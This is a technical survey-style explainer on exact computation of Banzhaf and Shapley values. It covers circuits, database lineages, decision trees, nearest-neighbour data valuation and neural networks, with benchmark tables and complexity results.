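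The size of a decision diagram can depend heavily on the variable order chosen during compilation. For the rule with 30 pairs, 60 nodes are enough if the diagram tests x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, because it only has to track whether the current pair is still incomplete. If it tests all the x variables before any y, it needs more than a billion nodes, because each non-empty set of x variables that are 1 leaves a different condition on the y variables and so needs its own node.

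In their circuit benchmarks, Harder and colleagues timed building the decision diagram separately from counting. Building it took 4 milliseconds for a formula with 45 variables and 54 seconds for one with 156. Once the larger diagram was built, computing the influence of one variable took 24 milliseconds. Counting directly on the list of clauses took 11 milliseconds for the same variable. At that rate, separate counts for all 156 variables would take about 2 seconds, so building the diagram would have been slower even for a full set of scores.

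Other compilers put fewer restrictions on the circuit's shape. The one in *Banzhaf Values for Facts in Query Answering* (Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues, 2023) first looks for parts of the formula that share no variables, which can be compiled separately. If there are none, it picks the variable that occurs most often and splits the formula into one case where that variable is 1 and another where it is 0. The cases are mutually exclusive and usually simpler, but each may need to be split again, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

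### Nearly a million database answers

The largest experiments with exact Banzhaf values on circuits come from databases. The players are stored facts, such as an actor's appearance in a film, and each fact's Banzhaf value measures how much it contributes to an answer. The *lineage* of an answer is a Boolean formula that is true for exactly the sets of facts that produce it. For the queries in the 2023 paper, lineages are monotone and are written as an "or" of "ands".

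Abramovich and colleagues tested their exact algorithm, ExaBan, on 301 queries over three datasets: Academic, the film database IMDB and the business benchmark TPC-H. They set a time limit of one hour per lineage. The 2025 paper used the same lineages to test a faster algorithm, LExaBan, and its version for Shapley values.

| Dataset | Lineages | Variables per lineage, average / largest | Solved by ExaBan | Solved by LExaBan | Solved by the Shapley version |
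|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 7,865 | 79 / 6,027 | 99.99% | 100% | 98.84% |
| IMDB | 986,030 | 25 / 27,993 | 99.63% | 99.98% | 99.89% |
| TPC-H | 165 | 1,918 / 139,095 | 91.52% | 93.33% | 91.52% |

These percentages overstate how well ExaBan handles large lineages, because most of the lineages are small. The average IMDB lineage has 25 variables, so a computer could list all 33 million of its coalitions. ExaBan solved nearly all lineages with fewer than 200 variables, usually within seconds, but only 25% of those with 1,600 to 3,200. The failures are also concentrated in certain queries. On TPC-H, ExaBan solved every lineage for only 7 of the 12 queries.

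The comparison method was an older compiler that first converts the lineage into a list of clauses. It solved fewer lineages on every dataset, and its median time on IMDB was 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.002 for ExaBan. But on the TPC-H lineages that both solved, the older method's median time was 0.08 seconds and ExaBan's was 0.89, so the paper's conclusion that ExaBan "consistently outperforms" it is too strong. ExaBan did better there on the hardest cases. Its slowest run took less than a second, while the older method's took 157 seconds.

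#### Stopping before the circuit is complete

A second algorithm, AdaBan, can stop before compilation is finished. It finds lower and upper bounds for the parts not yet compiled and combines them into an interval that is certain to contain the Banzhaf value. For a lower bound on a part's model count, it keeps only clauses that share no variables. For an upper bound, it keeps every clause but only one occurrence of each variable. Counting is easy in both cases because no variable repeats.

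The formula xy ∨ xz ∨ u is true in 11 of the 16 settings of its variables. Dropping xz leaves xy ∨ u, which is true in 10. Deleting the second x instead gives xy ∨ z ∨ u, which is true in 13. These two counts are lower and upper bounds on the original count. AdaBan keeps splitting the formula until the interval between its bounds is narrow enough to guarantee the requested accuracy.

With an allowed error of 10%, AdaBan solved about half of the IMDB lineages on which ExaBan failed, but only 2 of the 14 on TPC-H. Where both succeeded, AdaBan was on average 2.5 to 21 times faster, depending on the dataset. Its actual errors were usually far below 10%. Random sampling with 50 samples per variable was slower on average and much less accurate, though it treats the formula as a black box and so can't use its structure as AdaBan does.

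The ranking algorithm, IchiBan, uses the same intervals to find the k facts with the highest Banzhaf values. It discards a fact once its upper bound falls below the lower bounds of at least k others. With a 10% error allowed, it found the top ten facts almost perfectly, although in its worst IMDB case only six of the ten were right. On TPC-H, finding a guaranteed top three or top five took longer than computing every value exactly, because many facts were tied and their intervals could not separate.

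Ranking is also hard in theory for some queries. For yes-or-no queries that join several tables without using any table twice, Abramovich and colleagues prove that comparing two facts takes polynomial time if the query is *hierarchical*. A query is hierarchical if, for any two of its variables, the sets of tables that mention them are nested or disjoint. For any other query of this type, a polynomial-time comparison would give an efficient way to approximate the number of independent sets in a bipartite graph, which researchers widely believe is impossible.

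#### Using symmetry while compiling

LExaBan uses the two-pass method and also exploits the kind of symmetry that makes voting rules easy to count. If two variables occur in the same clauses, or in clauses that are otherwise identical, it replaces them with a single new variable. These merges reduced one lineage about Quentin Tarantino's films from ten clauses over seven facts to three clauses. The algorithm looks for new symmetries after every split, because fixing a variable can create them.

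This reduced the time and memory needed for the hardest cases. Among the IMDB lineages that ExaBan had solved, the longest time fell from 1,793 seconds to 16. LExaBan also solved 95% of the IMDB lineages on which ExaBan had failed, with a median time of 4.7 seconds. On the largest lineage that ExaBan could solve, memory use fell from 7.5 gigabytes to about 110 megabytes. But 11 of the 165 TPC-H lineages still exceeded the time limit, and one Academic lineage took 3,455 seconds, just under the limit.

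For 81% of queries, LExaBan computed the Banzhaf values for every answer in less time than the database took to run the query. The slower Shapley version did so for 47%.

The 2025 algorithms also handle queries that return a number. Sums are easy because the Banzhaf value is linear, so the algorithm can compute each fact's value for every term's lineage, multiply it by the number attached to that term, and add the results. Maximums are harder because the algorithm has to count the settings that produce each possible maximum. LExaBan was tested on 140 lineages from the seven TPC-H queries whose lineages could be generated within an hour, so the hardest queries may be missing. It computed every sum in at most 2 milliseconds but solved only 94% of the maximum cases, some of which took nearly an hour. On synthetic maximum queries over IMDB, the success rate was 62%.

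Learned models may be much harder to compile than these lineages. A database query produces many short clauses of the same form, often with interchangeable facts, while training rarely makes two features interchangeable. A long compilation can still be justified for a classifier, because we can reuse the same circuit for every prediction we want to explain, whereas each database answer needs its own. Arenas and colleagues cite compilers for Bayesian classifiers, random forests and binary neural networks.

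## Why are decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers easy cases?

A decision tree needs no compiling, because its form already makes counting easy. Each internal node tests one feature against a threshold and sends the input left or right, until it reaches a *leaf*, which holds a prediction. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the paths to the leaves are disjoint products, each with a number attached. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new case the most common label among the k training examples closest to it. Counting is similarly easy here when the players are training examples, because at most k of them vote at a time.

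### A leaf depends only on its own path

Suppose a lender's tree gives applicants a score from 0 to 8. It first tests whether income is high. For applicants with high incomes, it then tests whether debt is low, and for the others, it tests whether savings are high. Half of the applicants in the training data had high incomes. A quarter of those had low debt, and half of the applicants with low incomes had high savings.

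Programs that explain trees often use a tree-specific removal rule called *path-dependent* removal. When the tree tests an absent feature, the calculation follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. A leaf's weight is then a product with one factor for each feature tested on its path. A present feature's factor is 1 if its value passes the tests on the path and 0 if it fails. An absent feature's factor is the share of training examples that continued along the path. A feature that the path never tests has no factor, so adding it to a coalition does not change the leaf's contribution.

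Because the Banzhaf value is linear, we can treat each leaf as a separate game and add the results. Each of the other features on the path is present in half of the coalitions, independently of the rest, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. A leaf therefore adds this amount to feature i's Banzhaf value:

leaf value × (i's factor when present − i's factor when absent) × the product, over the other features on the path, of the average of their two factors.

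For an applicant with high income, low debt and high savings, income has factors 1 and 1/2 at the leaf with value 8, a difference of 1/2. Debt has factors 1 and 1/4, which average 5/8. The leaf therefore adds 8 × 1/2 × 5/8 = 2.5 to income's Banzhaf value.

| Leaf | Leaf value | Income | Debt | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 8 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| High income, high debt | 4 | 0.75 | −2.25 | 0 |
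| Low income, high savings | 4 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Low income, low savings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | | 1.75 | 2.25 | 0.5 |

Each score is a weighted sum of the leaf values, with weights that don't depend on those values. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* uses this to test how stable a score is. In its example, a leaf with 20 positive examples out of 60 predicts 1/3. One more example with an unknown label would put the prediction between 20/61 and 21/61. Similar ranges for all the leaves give a range for each feature's score. The paper works this out for Shapley values and notes that Banzhaf values only need different weights.

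### Removing two factors of depth

The best-known algorithm for explaining trees is TreeSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020. It computes Shapley values in O(TLD² + n) time for n features and T trees, each with at most L leaves and depth at most D. Karczmarz and colleagues found faster algorithms, which take O(TLD + n) time for Shapley values and O(TL + n) for Banzhaf values.

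One factor of D comes from the Shapley weights. As the algorithm moves down the tree, it keeps a record of the average weight reaching the current node. This record is a single number for Banzhaf values, but for Shapley values it needs a separate entry for each possible number of present features, up to D + 1 in total. To find a feature's contribution at a leaf, the algorithm removes that feature from the record, which takes one division for Banzhaf values and about D steps for Shapley values.

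The other factor of D comes from repeating this removal for every feature on every leaf's path. Karczmarz and colleagues noticed that many leaves can share one removal, because once a path has tested a feature for the last time, that feature's factor is fixed for all the leaves below. The improved algorithm adds up the records of those leaves on its way back up the tree and removes the feature once from the sum. This takes one removal per node, and a binary tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes. The Shapley version also has to pad shorter records with dummy features, because it can only add records of equal length.

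No algorithm can improve on the growth rate for Banzhaf values, because reading the trees takes time proportional to TL and writing the scores takes time proportional to n.

Karczmarz and colleagues timed their algorithms on four datasets, ranging from 506 Boston house prices to 1.5 million flights with 647 features. For each dataset they trained one deep tree and one set of *gradient-boosted trees*, a series of shallower trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. They compared their Banzhaf program with three Shapley programs.

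| Dataset and model | Maximum depth | Banzhaf | Fastest Shapley program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, boosted | 6 | 0.48 s | 0.56 s | 1.2 |
| Health insurance, boosted | 4 | 24 s | 35 s | 1.5 |
| NHANES health survey, boosted | 4 | 50 s | 88 s | 1.8 |
| Flights, boosted | 10 | 13 min | 48 min | 3.6 |
| Boston, single tree | 10 | 0.41 s | 0.41 s | 1.0 |
| NHANES, single tree | 40 | 3.6 s | 35 s | 9.8 |
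| Health insurance, single tree | 60 | 4.9 min | 23 min | 4.7 |
| Flights, single tree | 100 | 14 min | 5.2 h | 21 |

Only two of the eight models show the order-of-magnitude speed-up the paper describes, and both are very deep single trees. Boosted trees, which are more common in practice, gained much less. The new Shapley algorithm was a smaller improvement. On these datasets it took at best about a quarter less time than the faster of the two older programs, although it did much better on large artificial trees.

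*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) has since removed most of the Banzhaf value's speed advantage. Like the circuit method, it computes Shapley values by averaging weighted Banzhaf values over all probabilities p from 0 to 1 that each other feature is present. For a tree, each weighted Banzhaf value is a polynomial in p, so a standard method called Gauss–Legendre quadrature can find the average exactly from the values at a few well-chosen points. If no path tests more than d different features, d/2 points, rounded up, are enough.

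In practice, Wettenstein and colleagues always use eight points, which they found gives results as accurate as 32-bit arithmetic allows, even for very deep trees. The calculation at each node then takes the same time at any depth, and a processor can handle several points at once. On 12 models built with XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, the method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. XGBoost has adopted the code. Computing Shapley values for trees now takes only a fixed multiple of the time needed for Banzhaf values, so speed is a weak reason to choose one over the other.

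### Errors in deep trees

Karczmarz and colleagues also argued that Banzhaf values can be computed more accurately. They built lopsided artificial trees in which only the first feature tested has any effect, so the correct scores are known. The error in the Shapley values grew exponentially with depth and made the results useless at a depth of about 50, while the error in the Banzhaf values stayed negligible. This is probably because the Banzhaf calculation removes a feature by division, which barely changes a number's relative error. Removing a feature from a Shapley record requires repeatedly subtracting rounded numbers, which lets errors build up.

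Later work shows that the errors come from particular algorithms, and that Shapley values can be computed accurately. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) traced the errors of Linear TreeShap, a fast algorithm from 2022, to a matrix that greatly magnifies rounding errors. They instead average weighted Banzhaf values, as Wettenstein and colleagues do. Linear TreeShap's errors were up to 10^15 times as large as those of their method.

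Shapley values must add up to a known total, a property called efficiency, which helps detect errors in programs that compute them for trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) measures a program's accuracy by the gap between the sum of its Shapley values and this total, and classes the program as broken if the gap exceeds 0.0001. Banzhaf values have no such known total, so a faulty program is harder to notice.

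### Do the two values rank features alike?

Karczmarz and colleagues tested whether Banzhaf and Shapley values rank features in the same order. For each prediction, they counted how many swaps of any two features it would take to turn one ranking into the other. The averages were as follows.

| Dataset | Boosted, top 3 | Boosted, top 10 | Single tree, top 3 | Single tree, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
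| Boston | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.08 | 1.73 |
| NHANES | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 4.33 |
| Health insurance | 0.02 | 0.73 | 1.10 | 6.79 |
| Flights | 0.23 | 3.08 | 0.84 | 6.39 |

The rankings agree closely for the shallow boosted trees. For the deepest single trees they hardly agree by this measure, since two random orders of ten features differ by 7.1 swaps on average. The measure can overstate disagreement, because moving one feature from first place to last counts as nine swaps even if the others keep their order. Still, the paper's conclusion that the two methods give "essentially the same explanations" holds only for the shallower models.

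Karczmarz and colleagues attribute the disagreement on deep trees mainly to numerical errors in the Shapley values, citing a health-insurance case in which two Shapley programs gave very different scores. But some of the disagreement is probably genuine. With a single point, p = 1/2, the quadrature method gives the Banzhaf value. This equals the Shapley value when no path tests more than two features, so the two values are identical for the lender's tree. Paths that test more features need more points, so the two values can differ. Comparing Banzhaf values with the output of one of the newer Shapley programs would show how much of the disagreement is genuine.

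Agreement is also closer when we average over many predictions. For three of the four boosted models, the 20 most important features came out in the same order when Karczmarz and colleagues ranked them by the average size of their scores. They prove a theorem that partly explains this. It has four conditions:

- Every feature is 0 or 1.
- All 2^n possible inputs are equally common in the data.
- v(S) is the average output over all inputs that agree with the explained input on S.
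- Changing a given feature from 0 to 1 never lowers the output, or never raises it.

Under these conditions, the average size of that feature's score over all inputs is the same for Shapley values, Banzhaf values and any other weighted average of marginal contributions. It equals half the average absolute change in the output when the feature flips. For a yes-or-no model, this is half the feature's influence.

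The proof treats each coalition S separately. When feature i joins S, v changes by half the average of f(x) − f(x with i flipped), taken over the inputs x that agree with the explained input on S and i. By the last condition, these differences all have the same sign, so none of them cancel. Averaging the size of the change over all explained inputs therefore gives every input equal weight, whatever S is. This average is the same for every coalition, so the weights on the coalitions make no difference.

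The theorem applies to Straffin's two committees. Banzhaf and Shapley values rank the committees' members differently when everyone votes yes and absent members count as voting no. If we instead average over all possible votes and fill in absent votes at random, both values are 0.094 for a member of the first committee and 0.086 for a weight-1 member of the second.

Without the last condition, differences can cancel in some coalitions but not in others, so the weights matter again. For example, for the parity of three inputs, the Banzhaf values have an average size of 1/8 and the Shapley values 1/6. Trained trees generally do not meet this condition or the one about equally common inputs. The theorem makes close agreement on average less surprising but does not guarantee it, and it does not cover the ranking for a single prediction.

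Two rankings can also agree when both are poor. Li and colleagues consider the task of finding the features that raise a prediction most when present and lower it most when absent. They prove that no linear score, including the Banzhaf and Shapley values, can reliably put every pair of feature sets in the right order.

### Trees as Boolean formulas

Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, extend fast exact methods to large sets of reference rows. Their algorithm, WOODELF, compares the input being explained with one baseline row and turns each leaf into a product of present and absent features. At each test on the path there are four possibilities:

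- If both the actual value and the baseline value pass, the product stays as it is.
- If only the actual value passes, the feature must be present.
- If only the baseline value passes, the feature must be absent.
- If neither passes, the input cannot reach the leaf.

In one example, a leaf with value 4 requires age below 55, sugar of at least 75 and cholesterol below 210. The prediction being explained is for a 35-year-old with sugar 60 and cholesterol 200, and the baseline is age 60, sugar 80 and cholesterol 180. Age must be present because only the person's age meets the condition, and sugar must be absent because only the baseline sugar does. Cholesterol is irrelevant because both values are below 210. The leaf therefore becomes 4(age ∧ ¬sugar).

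A product of m features with leaf value w adds w/2^(m−1) to the Banzhaf value of each feature that must be present, and subtracts the same amount for each feature that must be absent. This leaf therefore adds 2 to the value for age and subtracts 2 from the value for sugar. The algorithm comes with a proof for Banzhaf values, and also computes Shapley values and interactions between pairs of features. Each of these takes time proportional to the length of the formula, so the time needed for Banzhaf values grows at the same rate as for the others.

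The main gain is for marginal removal, which averages over many baseline rows. On a dataset of network intrusions, Nadel and Wettenstein explained about 3 million cases using 5 million baseline rows. Pairing every case with every row would take about 15 trillion comparisons. WOODELF instead groups the rows by which tests on a leaf's path they pass. A path with six tests has at most 64 patterns of passes and failures, so the algorithm goes through the baseline rows only once. It computed all the Shapley values in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes. The published timings do not include Banzhaf values.

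This makes it easier to avoid path-dependent removal, which can give different scores to trees that make the same predictions. Suppose two trees both compute "A and B", and in the training data A and B are nearly always equal and each is 1 in half of the examples. For an input where both are 1, path-dependent removal gives A a score of about 1/2 and B a score of about 0 if the tree tests A first, because nearly every training example that passes the first test also passes the second. The scores are reversed if the tree tests B first. Marginal removal gives each feature about 1/4 for both trees.

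WOODELF scales poorly with tree depth because it prepares up to 3^D combinations of patterns for a path of length D. That is 729 at depth 6, which the experiments used, and about 10^19 at depth 40. For very deep trees, the algorithm of Karczmarz and colleagues remains the practical choice for Banzhaf values.

### Only the nearest examples can matter

In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the players are training examples, and v(S) is 1 if the classifier predicts a test case correctly using only the examples in S. Evaluating v(S) requires no training run, because the classifier looks up the k members of S closest to the test case.

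Adding example i to S can change v only if S contains fewer than k examples nearer than i, a property called *locality*. With k = 1, an example matters only if every nearer one is absent. Suppose there are three training examples whose labels, from nearest to farthest, are right, wrong and right. With no examples, the classifier makes no prediction and v is 0.

| Example | Label | Coalitions it changes | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
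|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | Right | ∅, {2}, {2, 3} | 3/4 | 5/6 |
| 2 | Wrong | {3} | −1/4 | −1/6 |
| 3 | Right | ∅ | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The second example does harm only when the first is absent and the third is present, because it then replaces a correct prediction with a wrong one.

Banzhaf values fall much faster with distance than Shapley values. With k = 5, the 50th nearest example can matter only if at most four of the 49 nearer ones are present. The chance of this is about 4 in 10 billion under the Banzhaf weights. It is 10% under the Shapley weights, because the number of nearer examples present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 49. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) show the effect on a small two-dimensional dataset in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*. When they added a distant cluster of randomly labelled examples,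 the added examples got Banzhaf values of zero and the Banzhaf values of the original examples did not change, but the total Shapley value of the original examples fell by more than 25%.

### Counting the votes of k neighbours

Many nearest-neighbour classifiers give closer examples larger votes. Zhang and colleagues count a vote as positive if the example has the right label and negative if it has the wrong one, so the prediction is correct when the total is above zero. With whole-number weights, they can count coalitions by their total vote, as in the table method for threshold rules. To value example i, the algorithm works as follows:

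1. Sort the examples by distance from the test case.
2. Count the sets of at most k other examples, grouped by size, total vote and farthest member.
3. For a set with fewer than k members, add i's vote to the total and check whether the prediction changes.
4. For a set with k members whose farthest member m is farther away than i, replace m's vote with i's and check again. Every example beyond m can be present or absent without affecting the vote, so each such set stands for 2^(n−m) coalitions, where m is the member's rank by distance and n is the number of training examples.
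5. Add up the counts, attach a minus sign if i has the wrong label, and divide by 2^(n−1).

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with four examples and k = 2. The last column shows what happens if all votes count equally.

| Example | Weighted vote | Banzhaf value, weighted | Banzhaf value, equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | +3 | 7/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | −2 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| 3 | +1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
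| 4 | −1 | −1/8 | −1/4 |

If votes are weighted, the first example can outvote any of the others. If all votes are equal, it can only tie with a neighbour that votes for the wrong class, and a tie counts as a failure, so the second example becomes the most influential.

The algorithm takes O(Wkn²) time for all the examples together, where W is the largest possible total of k weights. This is pseudo-polynomial, so large weights make it slow. Zhang and colleagues prove that the general problem is #P-hard by turning any threshold voting rule into a classifier. Each voter becomes a correctly labelled example with the same weight. One extra example has the wrong label and a vote of −(q − 1), where q is the quota. The value of k is large enough for every example to vote. When the extra example is present, the prediction is correct exactly when the others reach the quota. Their proof overlooks that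 a voter with positive weight is also pivotal when it joins the empty coalition. If all the weights are positive, the classifier's Banzhaf count is therefore one too high, but subtracting 1 repairs the argument.

This construction needs both large weights and a k as large as the training set. If all votes have equal weight, the total can only range from −k to k, and we only need to know whether the displaced neighbour's label is right. We can then reuse one set of tables for the nearer examples and another for the farther ones across all examples. This reduces the time to O(nk²), which is linear in the number of training examples when k is fixed.

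### Speed and usefulness

Zhang and colleagues measured running times on artificial data with k = 5, a single test case and a limit of ten hours. Listing all coalitions failed with 30 training examples. The weighted Banzhaf algorithm handled 10,000 examples and the unweighted one a million, while the corresponding exact Shapley algorithms could not finish with 10,000. The limits would be lower in real use, because the calculation has to be repeated for each test case.

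Shapley values are faster to compute when the value function is a *soft-label* score, which gives partial credit for the share of the vote that goes to the right label instead of scoring the final prediction as right or wrong. For the unweighted version, a formula makes Shapley values faster to compute than any of the Banzhaf values that Zhang and colleagues tested.

They also tested how useful the scores are on samples from 12 datasets, whose full sizes range from 5,404 to a million examples. In one test, they flipped 5% of the training labels and looked for the flipped examples among those with the lowest values. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flipped examples found with the share of flagged examples that had been flipped. Soft-label Shapley values beat the weighted Banzhaf values on 11 of the 12 datasets, for example by 0.52 to 0.18 on a fraud dataset. Shapley values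 computed by scoring each prediction as right or wrong did at least as well as the Banzhaf values on all 12, although many of the differences were small.

Banzhaf values worked better for improving the classifier. Flipping the labels of the lowest-valued examples often raised accuracy markedly, whereas the first corrections based on soft-label Shapley values often changed nothing. A mislabelled example surrounded by correctly labelled ones is easy to recognise, but it rarely decides a prediction. In tests that removed or selected the most valuable examples, Banzhaf and Shapley values performed about equally well. The main advantage of Banzhaf values here is therefore that they can be computed exactly and quickly when predictions are scored as right or wrong.

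The method does not work for regression, which averages the neighbours' numbers instead of taking a vote and sets v(S) to minus the squared error. The output can take any value, so there is no yes-or-no outcome for an example to change. Computing a weighted average also requires dividing by the neighbours' total weight, which varies between coalitions. Zhang and colleagues call the weighted problem open. Without weights, a different method should work, because the square of an average is a sum over pairs of neighbours, and for each pair we can count the coalitions of each size in which both are among the k nearest.

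### Few players, and one case at a time

Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers are easy cases because one calculation can cover many combinations of players. A leaf's contribution depends only on the features along its path, and a vote depends only on the k nearest examples present. Features off the path and examples farther away can be present or absent without changing the result.

An input reaches only one leaf, and a coalition has only one set of k nearest members (if no distances are tied), so the separate counts can be added. It would not be enough for each part of a rule to involve few players. Model counting is #P-hard even for an "or" of products with two variables each, because many products can be true at once and their coalitions overlap.

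## Can exact values be computed for a neural network?

Computing exact values is feasible for some small or narrow neural networks, but no known method is fast for every network. A first-layer neuron usually takes every input, and many neurons are active at once, so a network lacks the short paths of a decision tree and the few voters of a nearest-neighbour classifier. In 2026, a new exact method handled tables with up to 25 columns and one image divided into 64 patches.

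### What the hardness results rule out

Computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard even for logistic regression, which is a single neuron with a smooth output between 0 and 1. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* proves this even when the features are independent and all inputs are equally likely. The proof shows that a fast method for finding the neuron's average output would also solve the #P-hard problem of counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. A sigmoid network consists of such neurons, so computing its Shapley values is at least as hard.

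That theorem covers only Shapley values, but Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, prove the corresponding result for Banzhaf values. If the features are independent, computing Banzhaf values is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to a polynomial factor. They compute a Banzhaf value as the difference between two expected outputs, while their general method for semivalues needs 2n. Conversely, they compute the expected output by taking the Banzhaf values of all n features under n different input distributions and solving a set of linear equations.

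The second direction works for any semivalue that gives some weight to the empty coalition. Leave-one-out gives that coalition no weight, and it is easy to compute for any network because it needs only outputs with at most one feature absent.

These results assume that absent features take random values. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, show that the computation remains hard under the simplest removal rule, which sets absent features to a fixed baseline. They construct a sigmoid network that imitates a threshold voting rule, so that a voter's Shapley value exceeds a certain small number exactly when the voter has any power. Deciding whether a voter has any power is hard for threshold rules, so computing the Shapley value is hard too. They prove a similar result for recurrent networks with *ReLU* neurons. Recurrent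 networks process their inputs one at a time, and a ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.

The same argument works for Banzhaf values, because in a monotone game both values are positive exactly when the player is pivotal for at least one coalition. For ordinary ReLU networks, a short construction gives a stronger result. Take a threshold rule with whole-number weights and quota q, and let x be a coalition's total weight. Two ReLU neurons reproduce the rule exactly:

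ReLU(x − q + 1) − ReLU(x − q).

The first term exceeds the second by 1 if x is at least q, and both terms are 0 if x is at most q − 1. Since the Banzhaf and Shapley indices are #P-hard to compute for threshold rules, Banzhaf and Shapley values are #P-hard to compute even for a ReLU network with two hidden neurons.

This construction gives a hard problem only when the weights are large, because the table method for threshold rules handles small ones. With enough neurons, the problem is hard even when the weights are small. A network can represent a list of clauses that must all hold by using one hidden neuron per clause, which outputs 1 if the clause is true. The output neuron outputs 1 if all the hidden neurons do. Weights of 1, −1 and 0 are enough. If we add a clause that requires a new input z to be 1, z's Banzhaf count equals the model count of the original clauses, by the argument used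 earlier for f ∧ z.

In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) use a similar encoding for *binarised* networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are all 1 or −1. They prove that computing Shapley values for these networks is hard even with a single hidden layer.

| Network | Absent features | Shapley values | Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, even a single neuron | Drawn independently | Published proof | Published proof |
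| Sigmoid or recurrent ReLU | Fixed baseline | Published proof | Same argument works |
| Binarised, one hidden layer | Drawn at random | Published proof | Follows for a fixed baseline by adding a clause |

All of these are worst-case results. They make it very unlikely that any algorithm is fast for every network of a given type, but a particular network may still be easy. With 15 inputs, for example, there are only 32,768 coalitions, so we can list them all. The proofs also use networks designed to encode a number puzzle or a logical formula, and training may rarely produce anything similar.

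### Counting coalitions by first-layer sums

Symmetry can help if the first layer is very narrow. Suppose the inputs are 0 or 1, and the first layer has h neurons whose weights are all 1 or −1. The network's output depends only on the h weighted sums these neurons compute, so two coalitions with the same sums give the same output, however complicated the later layers are. We can therefore count coalitions by their list of sums, as the table method counts them by total weight.

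For example, suppose a network has four inputs and two first-layer neurons. The first neuron computes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, and the second computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄. The network outputs 1 if the first sum is at least 2 and the second is at least 1. We can find the Banzhaf value of x₁ by grouping the eight coalitions of the other inputs by their sums.

| Sums without x₁ | Coalitions | Sums with x₁ | Change in output |
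|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 1 | (3, −1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 2) | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | (3, 1) | 1 |
| (3, −1) | 1 | (4, 0) | 0 |

The output rises for 1 + 2 = 3 of the eight coalitions, so the Banzhaf value is 3/8.

With n inputs, each sum can take at most n + 1 values, so there are at most (n + 1)^h different lists of sums. A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 binary inputs, which gives these limits:

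| First-layer neurons | Lists of sums, at most | Memory at 8 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 6 kilobytes |
| 2 | 616,225 | 5 megabytes |
| 3 | 5 × 10^8 | 4 gigabytes |
| 4 | 4 × 10^11 | 3 terabytes |
| 8 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 10^12 terabytes |

Exact computation is feasible for three neurons on an ordinary computer, but four would need a very large one. The exact counts can have over 700 binary digits, too many to fit in 8 bytes, but we can compute their remainders modulo a dozen or so primes in separate runs, as Kurz did with three primes for the IMF.

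Two inputs with the same weight in every first-layer neuron are interchangeable, so they have the same global Banzhaf value and we only need to calculate it once. With h neurons there are only 2^h possible combinations of weights, so a network with three neurons has at most eight different values across its 784 pixels. Computing Shapley values would require a separate table entry for each coalition size, which makes the table up to 785 times larger, so a Shapley table for three neurons could be as large as a Banzhaf table for four.

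This method is too limited for most trained networks. With 8-bit whole-number weights instead of 1 and −1, each sum could take about 100,000 values, so three neurons would need up to 10^15 entries. With real-valued weights, nearly every coalition could have its own list of sums. Grouping may also save nothing when there are few inputs. For 22 inputs and eight neurons, the limit on entries is 23^8, or about 78 billion, but there are only about 4 million coalitions.

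### Published results on narrow networks

The closest published result is a theorem by Marzouk and colleagues on binarised networks. They rewrite each neuron as a test of whether at least R of its inputs have the value that the neuron's weights favour. For a network of width W (at most W neurons per layer), the rewriting takes R^W steps times a polynomial in the depth, the number of inputs and the number of values each input can take. Computing the Shapley values from the result then takes time polynomial in its size.

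For a fixed width, the total time is polynomial in the number of inputs, but the exponent can grow with the width. If R is also fixed, the exponent no longer grows with the width, so networks with many layers and inputs are feasible. R can replace n + 1 as the base because a neuron's output doesn't change once R of its inputs have the favoured value, so counting can stop there.

A small R is realistic mainly for neurons with few inputs. If a neuron has 784 inputs and activates when at least 10 of them have the favoured value, nearly all of the 2^784 possible input combinations will activate it, so its output gives later layers almost no information.

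The method converts the network into a *tensor train*, a chain of small arrays with one array for each input. Multiplying the arrays in order gives the network's output, much as the table method updates its totals one player at a time. The Shapley weights form a second chain, and combining the two chains gives the scores. A parallel computer can multiply neighbouring arrays in pairs and repeat this with the results until one array remains, which takes ten rounds for a chain of 784 arrays.

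Banzhaf values would simplify the second chain. For Shapley values, its arrays need n² rows, or about 615,000 for 784 inputs, to track both the coalition's size and the feature being scored. Coalition size doesn't affect the Banzhaf weights, so n rows would be enough, or one row if we score one feature at a time. The chain for the network itself, which is the source of the factor R^W, would stay the same size.

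Another way to handle binarised networks is to compile them into a circuit. *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) converts a binarised network into a list of clauses, then into a type of decision diagram, and then into a deterministic, decomposable circuit. In its experiments, computing Shapley values on the circuit was far faster than computing them directly on the network. The two-pass method would also give Banzhaf values on the same circuit.

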